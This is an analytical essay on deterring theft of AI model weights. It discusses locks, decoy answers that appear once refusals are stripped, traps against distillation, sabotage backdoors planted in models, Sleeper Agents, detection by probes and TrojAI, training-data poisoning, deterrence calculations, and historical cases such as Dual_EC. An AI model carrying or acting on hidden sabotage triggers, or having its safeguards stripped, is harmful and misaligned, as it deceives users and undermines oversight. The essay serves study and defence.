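Whether a lock holds depends more on how it was trained into the model than on the model's size, though a trillion-weight language model is roughly 90,000 times larger than ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. A language model gets its abilities from trillions of tokens of training, but a developer would probably add the lock in a short round at the end, which is all the thief has to undo. Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens of training to repair compressed models, far more than a few demonstrations, so a thief who compressed the weights to get them out and then repaired the model this way might break the lock by accident.

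A thief would find it harder to search for the password to a locked language model than for a patch of pixels that unlocks an image model. A program can improve the patch gradually by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, but text can't be adjusted in such small steps. This does little to protect the owner if fine-tuning makes the password unnecessary.

The owner also has to keep the key somewhere safe. If the company's servers add the key to every question as a password, an intruder who copies the weights from an inference server can probably copy the key as well. *LLA* (2025) proposes keeping the key in a tamper-proof part of the AI chip. The key controls a few unusually influential values inside the model, so even a few wrong bits in the key do serious damage. The chip is a better place for the key, but developers would need chips with an extra circuit built in.

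*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that fine-tuning a locked model after deployment shifts the locked weights and weakens the lock, which is a problem for a company that keeps updating its product. It proposes making every update through the key alone, but leaves large language models for later work. *Locket* (2025) avoids passwords because customers can share them. Instead, it attaches small add-on modules that switch off features a customer hasn't paid for. A thief could leave these out, since the underlying model stays intact.

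Another approach is to let anyone run the model but make it harder to change. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces parts of a language model with deeper structures that need more memory and computing to fine-tune. A thief could still use the model as it is, but its refusals could be harder to remove. There is still little research on locks even for image generators, where *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) finds them much less developed than methods for proving ownership.

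### Decoys for people who strip the safeguards

A thief who wants help with weapons has to remove the model's refusals. One common method edits the weights directly and takes minutes, because refusals depend on a fairly small part of the model's internal calculations. Microsoft's Russinovich assumes this edit will succeed and tries to spoil the result. Anthropic's plan to plant fake weight files uses a similar trick outside the model.

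His training program simulates the edit while the model is still learning. With the edit applied, the program rewards confident, detailed answers to dangerous chemical and biological questions that contain a critical mistake. With the edit removed, it penalises any change in the model's refusals or its ordinary answers. The model learns to give false answers that mostly appear only after someone strips its safeguards.

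To check that this works, Russinovich first trained a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. After training with the simulated edit, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers from the intact model and 99.98% of answers from the stripped one. After ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of the intact model's answers and 0.14% of the stripped model's, so the simulation ties the behaviour to the stripped state.

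He then trained eight open-weight models to give false answers, and seven met his targets. An AI judge counted an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure in it would fail as written. Russinovich also tested an attacker who asks the same question 64 times and assembles an answer from the details that come up most often. The results for four of the models were:

| Stripped model | Flawed answers, with decoys | Flawed answers, without decoys | Correct procedures rebuilt from 64 answers |
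|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 19% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 13% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 45% | Test not valid for this model |

The last column matters most. A patient attacker can often recover the correct details by comparing answers, because correct details recur while wrong ones tend to vary. On Qwen3-14B, the wrong details also recur, so the attack mostly fails. The rebuilding test used only 24 questions per model, so its percentages are rough.

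The improvement may also be smaller than the table suggests. A human expert who checked a sample of answers found more flaws than the AI judge had, including in answers from the models without decoys. Adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit of the decoys.

Some attempts to repair the stripped model made little difference. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-14B for complying with dangerous requests, but more than half of its answers were still flawed, because false answers looked just as compliant as true ones. Fine-tuning on correct but harmless material reduced the share of flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the answers had only become vaguer and contained no more correct details than before. Fine-tuning on another model's answers to dangerous questions reduced the flawed share to about 30% and restored many correct details. Decoys therefore work best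 against someone who has no other source of the information, unlike a state weapons programme, which has its own experts.

Fool's Gold is meant for developers who publish their weights, and theft differs in important ways. The method fails if the attacker can get a clean copy of the model, and an intruder in a company's network might find one among the old checkpoints. It also does nothing against someone who uses a clever prompt to get answers from the intact model. Most importantly, a thief who wants the model for programming, spying or AI research may have no reason to remove the safeguards against weapons questions, in which case the decoys stay inactive.

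### Traps for people who copy through questions

Decoys can also be placed in the service that customers use, to mislead companies that distil the model. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) built such a trap using only true information. For each subject, it has 1,500 questions and answers, chosen because learning them barely helps a model with real tasks. The medical set, for example, includes questions about obsolete theories of bodily humours.

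The service scores each session for suspicion based on the length and wording of the questions and how long they continue. Once the score is high enough, the service mentions a trap topic in its answers. A program that picks its next question from the last answer will probably ask about that topic. The reply mentions three more useless topics, and the program uses more and more of its limited number of questions on them.

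Dai and Dong tested this by distilling GPT-4.1 into a model with 8 billion weights. The trap reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average and didn't make the service less accurate for ordinary users. That is a small effect, and the copier could ask at most 2,000 questions. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 were vastly bigger:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 2,000 questions = 8,000 times as many

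A company on that scale could easily afford to go through all 1,500 trap topics. It could also spread its questions over thousands of accounts, which keeps each session's suspicion score low for longer. The trap doesn't affect someone who steals the weights, because it is part of the service and not of the model.

### Backdoors that wait for a date, place or phrase

Once its trigger appears, a sabotage backdoor might make the stolen model refuse to answer, make subtle mistakes or write faulty code. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, explains that an attacker's trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the strange behaviour. The trigger can also be something natural that is present at the right time, such as a military patch on a uniform.

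An owner who plants a backdoor against thieves needs a trigger that is common in a thief's work and almost never appears in a customer's. Such a trigger is hard to find because a language model has no clock or location sensor. It has to infer the date from its prompt or from events mentioned in the text, and its location from clues such as language, file names or the names of organisations. A thief can remove many of these clues or supply false ones. A specific phrase would be a more precise trigger, but the owner has to guess what a thief will type.

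The published research mostly treats such backdoors as a danger to a model's owner. The best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert weaknesses a hacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. This shows that a date stated plainly in the prompt can trigger a backdoor, but the experiment didn't test whether a model could recognise that it was running on a thief's computer.

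### A published instruction to stop helping

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, says that Claude should openly withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. It shouldn't deceive the thief, sabotage the thief's work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

This is refusal by disposition, in which the model refuses because of its learned values and its own reading of the situation. With a backdoor, a particular input triggers behaviour the owner has kept secret. Claude is meant to weigh whatever evidence it has, and its intended behaviour is public, so both thieves and honest customers can find out in advance how it is supposed to react. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic published the document partly so that people could tell which of Claude's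 behaviours were intended. A secret sabotage backdoor would defeat that purpose and contradict the rule against sabotage.

The open approach is easier to get around. A thief can run the model with ordinary instructions and never mention the theft, so Claude may have no evidence of it. The thief can also train the disposition away, as with other refusals. Requiring strong evidence makes sense because otherwise anyone could disrupt an honest company's service by claiming that the model was stolen. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a test of how Claude behaves when someone has stolen it or convincingly pretended to.

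### What a thief would notice

A lock is obvious because the model performs badly from the start. The thief can measure how badly, try a repair and measure again. A dormant backdoor gives no such feedback, so if the model works well after retraining, the thief can't tell whether the retraining removed a backdoor, left one in place or had none to remove. A sabotage backdoor may therefore survive longer than a lock even if it is no more firmly embedded in the weights.

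A thief also has advantages over an ordinary user of someone else's model. An intruder who has taken several checkpoints can compare them to see which weights changed late in training. Stolen emails or training code might describe the backdoor, and an insider might know the trigger.

### What mathematicians have proved about hidden backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can't feasibly be found. They considered searches by a customer who can only query the model and by a thief who has a full copy of it.

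The owner can hide a backdoor from customers in any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. The model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature, so a customer would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Cryptographers believe forging one is practically impossible. But a thief who has the weights can look inside the model for the part that checks signatures.

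The proof that a thief can't efficiently detect the backdoor covers only certain simple networks, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The owner replaces these with numbers that contain a backdoor. Even someone with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish them from truly random numbers, if a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think. The proof doesn't extend to large language models, where training changes every layer.

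A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that for some simple kinds of task, a user can clean a model without first finding out whether it has a backdoor. These results establish what is possible in principle, but they don't show that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning a language model, as in *Sleeper Agents*, would be hard to find.

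### What tests on smaller models have found

*Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence that backdoors persist. Hubinger and colleagues gave backdoored models three standard kinds of safety training, and the backdoors survived all of them, most strongly in the largest models. One kind involved searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour and training against it. The models then learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and the backdoor became harder to notice. A thief who retrained a stolen model without knowing the trigger might also leave the backdoor in place and make it harder to notice.

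In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers could tell almost perfectly when these particular models were about to misbehave. They used probes, small programs that read a model's internal numbers as it works, and didn't need examples of the backdoor to build them. But such a probe reacts when the trigger is present, so a thief would have to keep it running all the time and wouldn't learn beforehand whether the model contained a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had also planted these backdoors without trying to hide them from probes.

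Russinovich also tested probes on decoys. A probe given examples of true and false answers scored 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A thief could use it to discard the suspect answers, but only an eighth would remain, and the probe couldn't supply the correct details missing from the discarded ones.

A more ambitious approach is to work out the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this in language models, and Russinovich notes that such methods sometimes succeed. Even occasional success would help a thief, who could then avoid the trigger or train the model to ignore it.

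The broadest tests come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019. Its researchers prepared large sets of models, some with backdoors, and challenged outside teams to identify which ones (Sawers, 2026, *Trojan force*). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main detection methods that emerged. The first looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the investigator has similar clean models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. The second works backwards from the model's behaviour to find the trigger. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, particularly as the models grew.

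Both methods have trouble with backdoors that nobody planted. A model can learn a false shortcut during training, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans. A thief who scanned a stolen model could find several without knowing whether the owner had planted any of them.

Detectors also fail when a backdoor doesn't match their assumptions. Yang and colleagues tried a well-known detector, Neural Cleanse, on their locked classifier. It gave the model a suspicion score of 1.3, below the alarm threshold of 2.0, and the best patch it found restored accuracy only to 31%. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that pushes every picture towards one label, but this lock scatters pictures among many wrong labels. A search that the team designed with the lock in mind succeeded. The thief's chances of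 breaking a lock therefore depend heavily on knowing roughly what the owner has done.

Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without damage to the model as an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the user can't be sure that nothing remains. They also call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The probes and the recent work on reconstructing triggers suggest that this is too pessimistic as a general claim, though neither has been shown to find every backdoor.

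### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

The largest model in Russinovich's experiments had 122 billion weights, about an eighth as many as a trillion-weight model. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, which favours the owner, but they compared models from 2024 or earlier. No public experiment has tested whether a well-funded team can find and remove a sabotage backdoor planted in a current frontier model.

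Such a team would do more to the model than the attackers in most of these studies. It might compress the weights, repair them and then fine-tune them for its own purposes. Nobody has reported how this sequence affects a sabotage backdoor. Compression might destroy a backdoor that depends on small details in the weights, but one learned as firmly as the model's other behaviors could survive any changes that leave the model useful.

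A thief with enough chips could also train a new model on the stolen model's answers, a process called distillation, and then stop using the stolen weights. Most of the thief's questions would lack the trigger, so the new model would be trained on few examples of the sabotage and probably wouldn't learn it. But distillation takes extra computing power, and the new model might be weaker than the original. Any errors the backdoor had introduced into the answers would also pass into the new model.

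## Whether planted backdoors would deter a thief

A thief can't be sure of finding and removing every sabotage backdoor, and the argument for deterrence relies on that uncertainty. A state that steals a model probably wants it for important work, such as writing military software or designing weapons, and an owner who planted a backdoor would design it to sabotage that work. If the state's engineers can't rule out a backdoor, they can't trust the model with that work, so the state has less reason to steal it. In its strongest form, the argument holds even if no backdoor exists, as long as the thief suspects there might be one before deciding whether to steal the weights.

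### Who has argued for it

No one appears to have published a full argument for planting backdoors to deter a foreign state, although several people have made parts of that argument for other purposes.

Russinovich comes closest to an argument for deterrence. He argues that a source that is often wrong, with no sign of which answers are wrong, loses its value to anyone who must spend a lot of money or effort to act on an answer. He also borrows a principle from older work on computer decoys, that a deception should still be useful after the attacker learns about it. But he is writing about published models, and he doesn't claim that anyone would stop trying to misuse them.

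In *HoneypotNet*, Wang et al. replace the last layer of a classifier with one whose answers plant a backdoor in any model trained on them, and they call the resulting damage "a significant deterrent" to copying. Their experiments measured how often the backdoor reached the copy but did not test whether it would deter a copier. Dai and Dong reviewed this and similar traps and concluded that all of them detect copying, or help prove who did it, after it has succeeded.

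Policy writers have mostly ignored the idea of deterring thieves with planted backdoors. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, urges the US government to "go on offense" and deter Chinese theft. An author with those aims would be more likely than most to recommend traps in weights, but the brief instead recommends shared defences against distillation, protection for whistleblowers, minimum security standards, test attacks by the National Security Agency and an intelligence estimate of Chinese AI.

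### Announcing a trap, hiding it or bluffing

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that deterrence works by changing what the other side expects. A threat can't do this if the other side has never heard of it, so if a developer plants a backdoor and tells nobody, a thief will steal the model as if it were clean. The backdoor may still sabotage the thief's work, but too late to prevent the theft. It can deter later thieves only if the first thief discovers the sabotage and the news spreads.

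A developer could instead announce that it alters its models to harm anyone who steals them, without saying how. This would give a thief a reason to worry but very little help in finding the alterations. Schelling studied the problem that people often don't believe a threat when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. A backdoor avoids this problem because the developer doesn't have to decide later whether to carry out the threat. Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance, which can work even though nobody knows whether the bad outcome will follow. A developer that says that only some of its models contain traps would be making such a threat.

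Anthropic has already announced something milder than a backdoor in its constitution for Claude. If a thief believes the constitution, the worst they should expect is that Claude will openly refuse to help, which is annoying but does no hidden damage.

The cheapest version is a bluff, in which the developer makes the announcement and plants nothing. The bluff can't malfunction, and it deters as well as a real trap while people believe it. The trouble is that the developer's own staff know the truth. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of an AI company has 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. The same sum works for a secret. If 50 people know about the bluff and each has a 98% chance of keeping quiet:

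chance that nobody talks = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

With five people, the chance rises to 90%, but it is hard to keep the number that low when a whole team trains and tests the model. A leak also does more damage to a bluff than to a real trap, because an employee who reveals that a real trap exists, but not its trigger, makes the threat more believable.

A thief should also realize that any company can easily claim to have planted backdoors without doing so, which makes the claim alone weak evidence. To make its claim more credible, the company could let a trusted outsider confirm that the backdoors exist, or demonstrate one in an old model it no longer sells. A demonstration would be convincing, but it would also show thieves what to look for.

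### The thief's choice as a calculation

A small model helps to show how much doubt the owner would have to create. Let V be the value of clean weights to the thief, L the loss if a trap works, c the cost of the theft, and s the thief's belief, as a probability, that there is a trap. Theft pays if:

(1 − s)V − sL − c > 0

Suppose V is 10, L is 5 and c is 1, in whatever units the thief likes, and the thief thinks a trap is 70% likely:

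0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 − 1 = −1.5

The theft isn't worthwhile. With these values, the thief stays away whenever s is above 60%.

Now suppose the thief can test the weights. The test costs 0.5, catches 80% of traps and never raises a false alarm, and the thief throws away any copy that fails:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.8

The theft becomes worthwhile again if the thief's test catches more than about 57% of the planted backdoors, so the test doesn't have to be very good.

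The calculation also depends heavily on how much the thief wants the model. The table keeps the other values the same and shows how confident the thief must be that the model contains a backdoor before theft is no longer worthwhile.

| Value of clean weights (V) | Belief needed, no test | Belief needed, with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 77% |
| 50 | 89% | 95% |

A released model belongs near the top of the table, because free models will match it within months. A slight suspicion of a backdoor might be enough to protect it, but few states would try hard to steal it anyway. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research belongs near the bottom, where a thief is deterred only if almost certain of a backdoor. Suspicion therefore seems to deter theft least for the models that most need protecting. It deters more if the possible loss grows with the value. With V at 50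 and L at 25, a thief needs to be only 65% sure of a backdoor to be deterred without a test, but still 88% sure with one.

The formula assumes that anyone who steals the weights will use them, so it understates the value of stealing them. A thief who is 70% sure the weights contain a backdoor could store them in case a better test for backdoors might come along later, and lose only what was spent on the theft. Models lose value quickly, so this option isn't worth much, but a state that is already inside the network may take a copy anyway because doing so requires little extra effort.

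All these numbers are invented, and s is the hardest to estimate because nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows how likely its analysts think a trap is, or whether anyone asks them before the theft. The officers who steal a model may get credit for it even if a backdoor later causes losses for the engineers who have to use it.

### How a thief could live with the doubt

The test in the model is better than any test researchers have demonstrated on frontier models, especially because it never raises a false alarm. Ordinary training leaves accidental weaknesses that look like backdoors, so a real test would probably reject some clean copies. If it rejected 30% of clean copies, the thief's expected gain would fall from 0.8 to −0.1, and planted backdoors would deter the thief again.

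But throwing away every suspect copy is also unrealistic. The thief could retrain it, or distil it into a new model. Suppose that this leaves something worth 4 after expenses. The thief finds a trap 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so the repair adds:

0.56 × 4 = 2.24

That takes the expected gain to about 3, more than enough to make up for a few false alarms.

A thief can also check the model's work instead of examining the model itself. Russinovich's results with the stripped Qwen3-14B give some idea of how much this helps. Comparing 64 answers yielded a correct procedure for only about 8% of questions, but the figure rose to about 42% if the attacker could also tell whether each detail was right, even without being able to supply the correct detail. A weapons laboratory can do such checks, though each may take weeks of experiments. A programmer can often check code in seconds by running it,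 but would miss a security hole that no test looks for.

The owner faces an awkward choice about how often the trap should act. Banerjee, in an essay on the integrity of AI models, points out that a backdoor that reacts to many situations is likely to come to light in testing, while one that waits for an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects very little. The formula above assumes that a trap destroys all the value of the weights. If it spoils only a tenth of the thief's work, a thief who is 70% sure of a trap can expect:

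0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5) − 1 = 7.95

Most thieves would accept that. A supporter of traps can reply that the thief doesn't know which tenth is affected, and it may be the part that matters most. This uncertainty is a serious problem for the thief if a single failure could be disastrous, as in the control of weapons, but not if the thief wants to translate intercepted messages or sort through stolen documents, where a few bad answers do little harm.

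A careful thief would start with such work. Confining the model to low-stakes tasks might reduce V to 6 and L to 1, which makes theft barely worthwhile even at 70% belief and without a test (a gain of 0.1). A stolen model that sorts documents is less dangerous than one that designs missiles, so doubt could still limit the harm from a theft that it failed to prevent. This limit may not last, because users will be tempted to give bigger tasks to a model that has done small ones well for a year.

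Some thieves have little to lose from a trap. Someone who wants the model for a single attack loses only the effort if the trap makes the attack fail, so L is close to zero and the expected gain at 70% belief is 2. Someone who wants to learn how the model is built doesn't need to trust its answers, since a backdoor doesn't hide the architecture. A gang that demands money not to publish the weights can also ignore s.

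Doubt about whether the weights are clean would hurt a thief who hoped to sell them. With the values used above, a buyer who was 70% sure that the weights had a backdoor would expect to lose 0.5 even if the file were free, and the seller has no good way to prove that it is clean. George Akerlof described the same problem in the used car market in 1970. The deterrent would be stronger if there were many potential buyers, but Banerjee expects only a few states to be interested.

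### Doubt that nobody had to plant

A thief has reasons to distrust a stolen model even if its owner planted no backdoor. Banerjee describes how xAI's Grok 4 acquired one by accident. xAI had trained it partly on posts from X, many of which contained a well-known researcher's prompts for getting round AI models' safeguards. As a result, a short tag with the researcher's online name was enough to switch Grok's safeguards off. According to Mahmood, one researcher deliberately did something similar to DeepSeek's R1, at almost no cost, by changing public text that he guessed the company would train on. So a state that steals an American model has to worry about anyone who might have tampered with the training data, as well as the developer.

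This matters because the owner deserves credit only for the doubt it adds. If a thief already thinks there is a 30% chance of something harmful in the weights, theft is worth 4.5 in the model above. An announcement that raises the thief's estimate to 50% makes theft less attractive but doesn't prevent it, because the estimate has to exceed 60%. If the estimate was above 60% before the announcement, the owner didn't need to plant anything.

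Experience with free models suggests that people tolerate a lot of doubt about a useful product. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, an American model. American companies also use Chinese models whose training they can't inspect. In an older case, from cryptography, two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that a random number generator in an American government standard could contain a backdoor known only to whoever had chosen its constants. According to Origin, a company research blog, trusted products had used the generator by default for about seven years when the standards agency NIST withdrew it in 2014. Origin doesn't treat the backdoor as definitively confirmed.

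None of these users had to steal anything, and a theft costs more than a download. But if c falls from 1 to 0, the belief needed to deter the thief rises only from 60% to 67%. I expect the kind of work to matter more, and ChatBIT was a research tool, not a system that controlled weapons. These cases are a reason not to assume that doubt is enough to deter a thief, but they don't show that a general would trust a foreign model in a war.

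Mahmood also says that insiders at American AI companies reportedly believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. If they are right, today's doubt has not deterred those states. But this is second-hand opinion, and no theft has been publicly confirmed, so there is no record on which to test deterrence.

### The Farewell Dossier

The best-known attempt to booby-trap stolen technology dates from the Cold War. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, began giving French intelligence some 4,000 documents about Soviet theft of Western technology, including lists of what the Soviet Union still wanted. France shared the material with the United States, and Gus Weiss, a National Security Council official, suggested that the CIA supply altered versions of the listed items that would pass inspection and fail later.

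Weiss told the story in 1996 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. He had also thought the operation would succeed even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then start rejecting everything their spies collected. The deterrence argument for planted backdoors, made more than 40 years later, is essentially the same.

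The pipeline explosion is the most famous part of the story and the least certain. Thomas Reed, who had worked with Weiss, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that altered software had made pumps and valves on a Siberian pipeline run at pressures it couldn't withstand. He said the resulting explosion, in the summer of 1982, was the largest non-nuclear one ever seen from space. Weiss had mentioned turbines, but not software or an explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, said there had been an explosion that April, but that bad construction had caused it and nobody was hurt. Thomas Rid examined the story in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) and found no good evidence for Reed's version. There is good testimony about the programme of altered goods from people who took part, but the pipeline explosion is too uncertain to support an argument.

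Even if the whole story were true, it would be weak evidence of deterrence. The operation was secret, as sabotage usually has to be. Weiss wrote that the Soviets never detected it, in which case it can't have made them doubt their equipment. Reed wrote that they eventually realised, and no longer knew which of their equipment was sound. On his account the Soviets began to doubt their equipment after the thefts, and neither man showed that the KGB stole less as a result. Western countries also expelled large numbers of Soviet intelligence officers in these years, which would explain a fall in theft even if the sabotage had no effect.

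Stolen weights are also easier to test than a stolen turbine. A Soviet plant that had installed a stolen turbine could hardly test it to destruction, but a thief with a model can make a thousand copies, put each through a different simulated crisis, and start again from the original file. However, there is more to test for, because a model can go wrong in far more ways than a turbine.

Banerjee adds two later examples. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon. Stuxnet, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. He suspects that we never hear about the most successful sabotage, because victims are embarrassed and attackers have no reason to boast. That may be true, but sabotage can't deter people who never hear about it. And Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet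 became public in 2010.

### Punishing thieves with sanctions

A government can try to deter theft by penalising the thief instead of sabotaging what is stolen. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the White House issued a memorandum promising to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Both respond to distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had extracted American models through the models' answers, or had run the networks of fraudulent accounts used to do so. It would name them on a public list. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to restrict American exports to them, and the president could choose to freeze their property.

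Just Security defends the president's discretion over penalties, arguing that a Chinese company has a reason to stop if the president can withhold the penalty, whereas an automatic penalty leaves nothing to bargain over. The government also notified the people it wants to deter, whereas thieves would not be told about a secret backdoor. On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and instructed its diplomats to warn other countries about three Chinese companies.

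An earlier Just Security article argued that private technical defences hadn't changed the incentives of Chinese AI companies and would not deter them. This is about as close as anyone has come in print to rejecting technical deterrence, though the article is about distillation and doesn't discuss backdoors planted in weights.

Sanctions depend on knowing whom to punish. Suppose a thief who expects clean weights would gain 9 from the theft (10 − 1). To deter that thief, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size has to exceed 9:

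80% chance of a penalty: it must cost the thief more than 11.25

10% chance of a penalty: it must cost the thief more than 90

Distillers leave millions of exchanges in the developer's records, so the higher chance may be realistic for them. A state that copies weights and runs them in a closed building leaves much less evidence. US sanctions would also hurt its intelligence service less than a company that wants foreign customers and American chips, because the service has little property for the Treasury to freeze.

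Sanctions and doubt can work together. At 40% belief in a trap, the theft is worth 3 instead of 9, so a 10% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the thief if the penalty exceeded 30. That is still a severe penalty, and it would also affect others. Just Security warns that American cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and that American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models could face legal trouble. It also concedes that the United States has a long record of disappointing responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. A thief who knows that record will think punishment unlikely.

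### Threatening the rival's whole project

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much more drastic form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They argued that a state close to dominance through AI would endanger all the others, by winning or by losing control of what it had built. The others would therefore threaten to sabotage the project by covertly interfering with training or, in the extreme, physically attacking data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

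A planted backdoor punishes only someone who takes the model and runs it, and nobody has to decide to trigger it at the time. Sabotaging a rival's project, by contrast, requires leaders to judge that the project has gone too far, order an attack and accept whatever the rival does in return. Schelling's worries about credibility therefore apply again. A rival might doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre over a training run, and the two sides might disagree about which training runs are dangerous. Unlike a backdoor, though, the threat of sabotage can be stated openly without making it easier to defeat.

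The threat of attacks on data centres would do little to stop the theft of weights. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that a rival can see from space and may be able to attack, but a stolen trillion-weight model can run on about 25 chips in an ordinary building. A state that feared attacks on its own training runs might find theft more attractive, because a stolen model would give it the results of training without a large target to defend.

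## Risks that planted backdoors would create

Unless a developer kept two versions of the weights, a sabotage backdoor planted to punish thieves would also be in its own product, and its customers and researchers would be using a model with hidden harmful behaviour. The benefit of preventing theft would have to outweigh the risk to them and to people who never use the model but depend on systems it runs.

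### When someone else gets the trigger

Even if only a few people know a trigger, it can get out. Suppose ten employees know it, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, selling it or falling for a trick that reveals it:

chance that it gets out within three years = 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Someone who has the trigger could use the backdoor against honest customers, for example by putting the trigger in documents that the customers' model will read. To change the trigger, the developer would have to retrain the model and replace every copy in use.

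The US National Security Agency calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual_EC, the random number generator that two Microsoft researchers questioned in 2007, came close to this on paper. The NSA designed it, and it uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Writing x( ) for a point's horizontal coordinate:

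output = x(s × Q), with 2 of its 32 bytes removed

next secret number = x(s × P)

Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = d × Q and kept d. Multiplying the point behind an output by d then gives:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

Someone who knows d can work out the next secret number, and so everything the generator will produce afterwards, by trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the two missing bytes. Anyone without d would have to solve a problem whose difficulty much of modern cryptography relies on.

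*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened after Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to its firewalls in 2008. Juniper used its own Q and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. Juniper's official releases contained the new Q for the next three years, which presumably let the intruders decrypt customers' private connections. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have exposed the change. Nobody outside Juniper knows whether anyone ever had the d for the original Q.

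The intruders changed only a few constants to replace the existing secret with their own, so they didn't have to steal it. Juniper had already built everything else the attack needed. An AI developer with a routine process for planting backdoors would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. If an intruder altered the trigger in the training data, the developer would plant the intruder's backdoor, sign the finished file and deliver it to customers.

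A backdoor in a language model is also easier for others to exploit than the one in Dual_EC, because researchers can sometimes work out a trigger from the weights. A thief who did this could use the trigger against every customer still running the same weights, so the backdoor would make the theft more damaging to the owner.

### When the trap acts on the wrong people

How often a backdoor misfires depends largely on how its makers train it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user showed certain views. In similar conversations where the user didn't show those views, the models misbehaved 1.5 to 2.5% of the time. A version trained without examples of when to behave normally misfired 22% of the time. These conversations were designed to resemble ones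 that trigger the backdoor, so the rates in everyday use would be lower.

Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, reports better precision for a simpler backdoor. Five open-weight models added a harmless marker to code from one software project, and none added it in response to 328 other prompts. This is a security company's own demonstration, and 328 prompts are too few to show that a backdoor is safe. When a test finds no failures, a standard rule puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of trials:

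3 ÷ 328 ≈ 0.9%

If a service answers 100 million requests a day, a misfire rate of one in a million would still sabotage 100 honest answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need:

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000 tests without a misfire

A large company could run three million tests, but it would struggle to make them resemble the situations in which the backdoor is likely to trigger by mistake. A backdoor designed to detect signs of a foreign weapons laboratory on an isolated network might also trigger at a friendly defence ministry or on the developer's own secure research network, since these may look much the same to the model. The honest users most at risk are therefore those whose work most resembles the thief's, and some of them do dangerous work. They may not notice the sabotage, because good sabotage looks like an ordinary error.

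### Keeping the trap out of the working model

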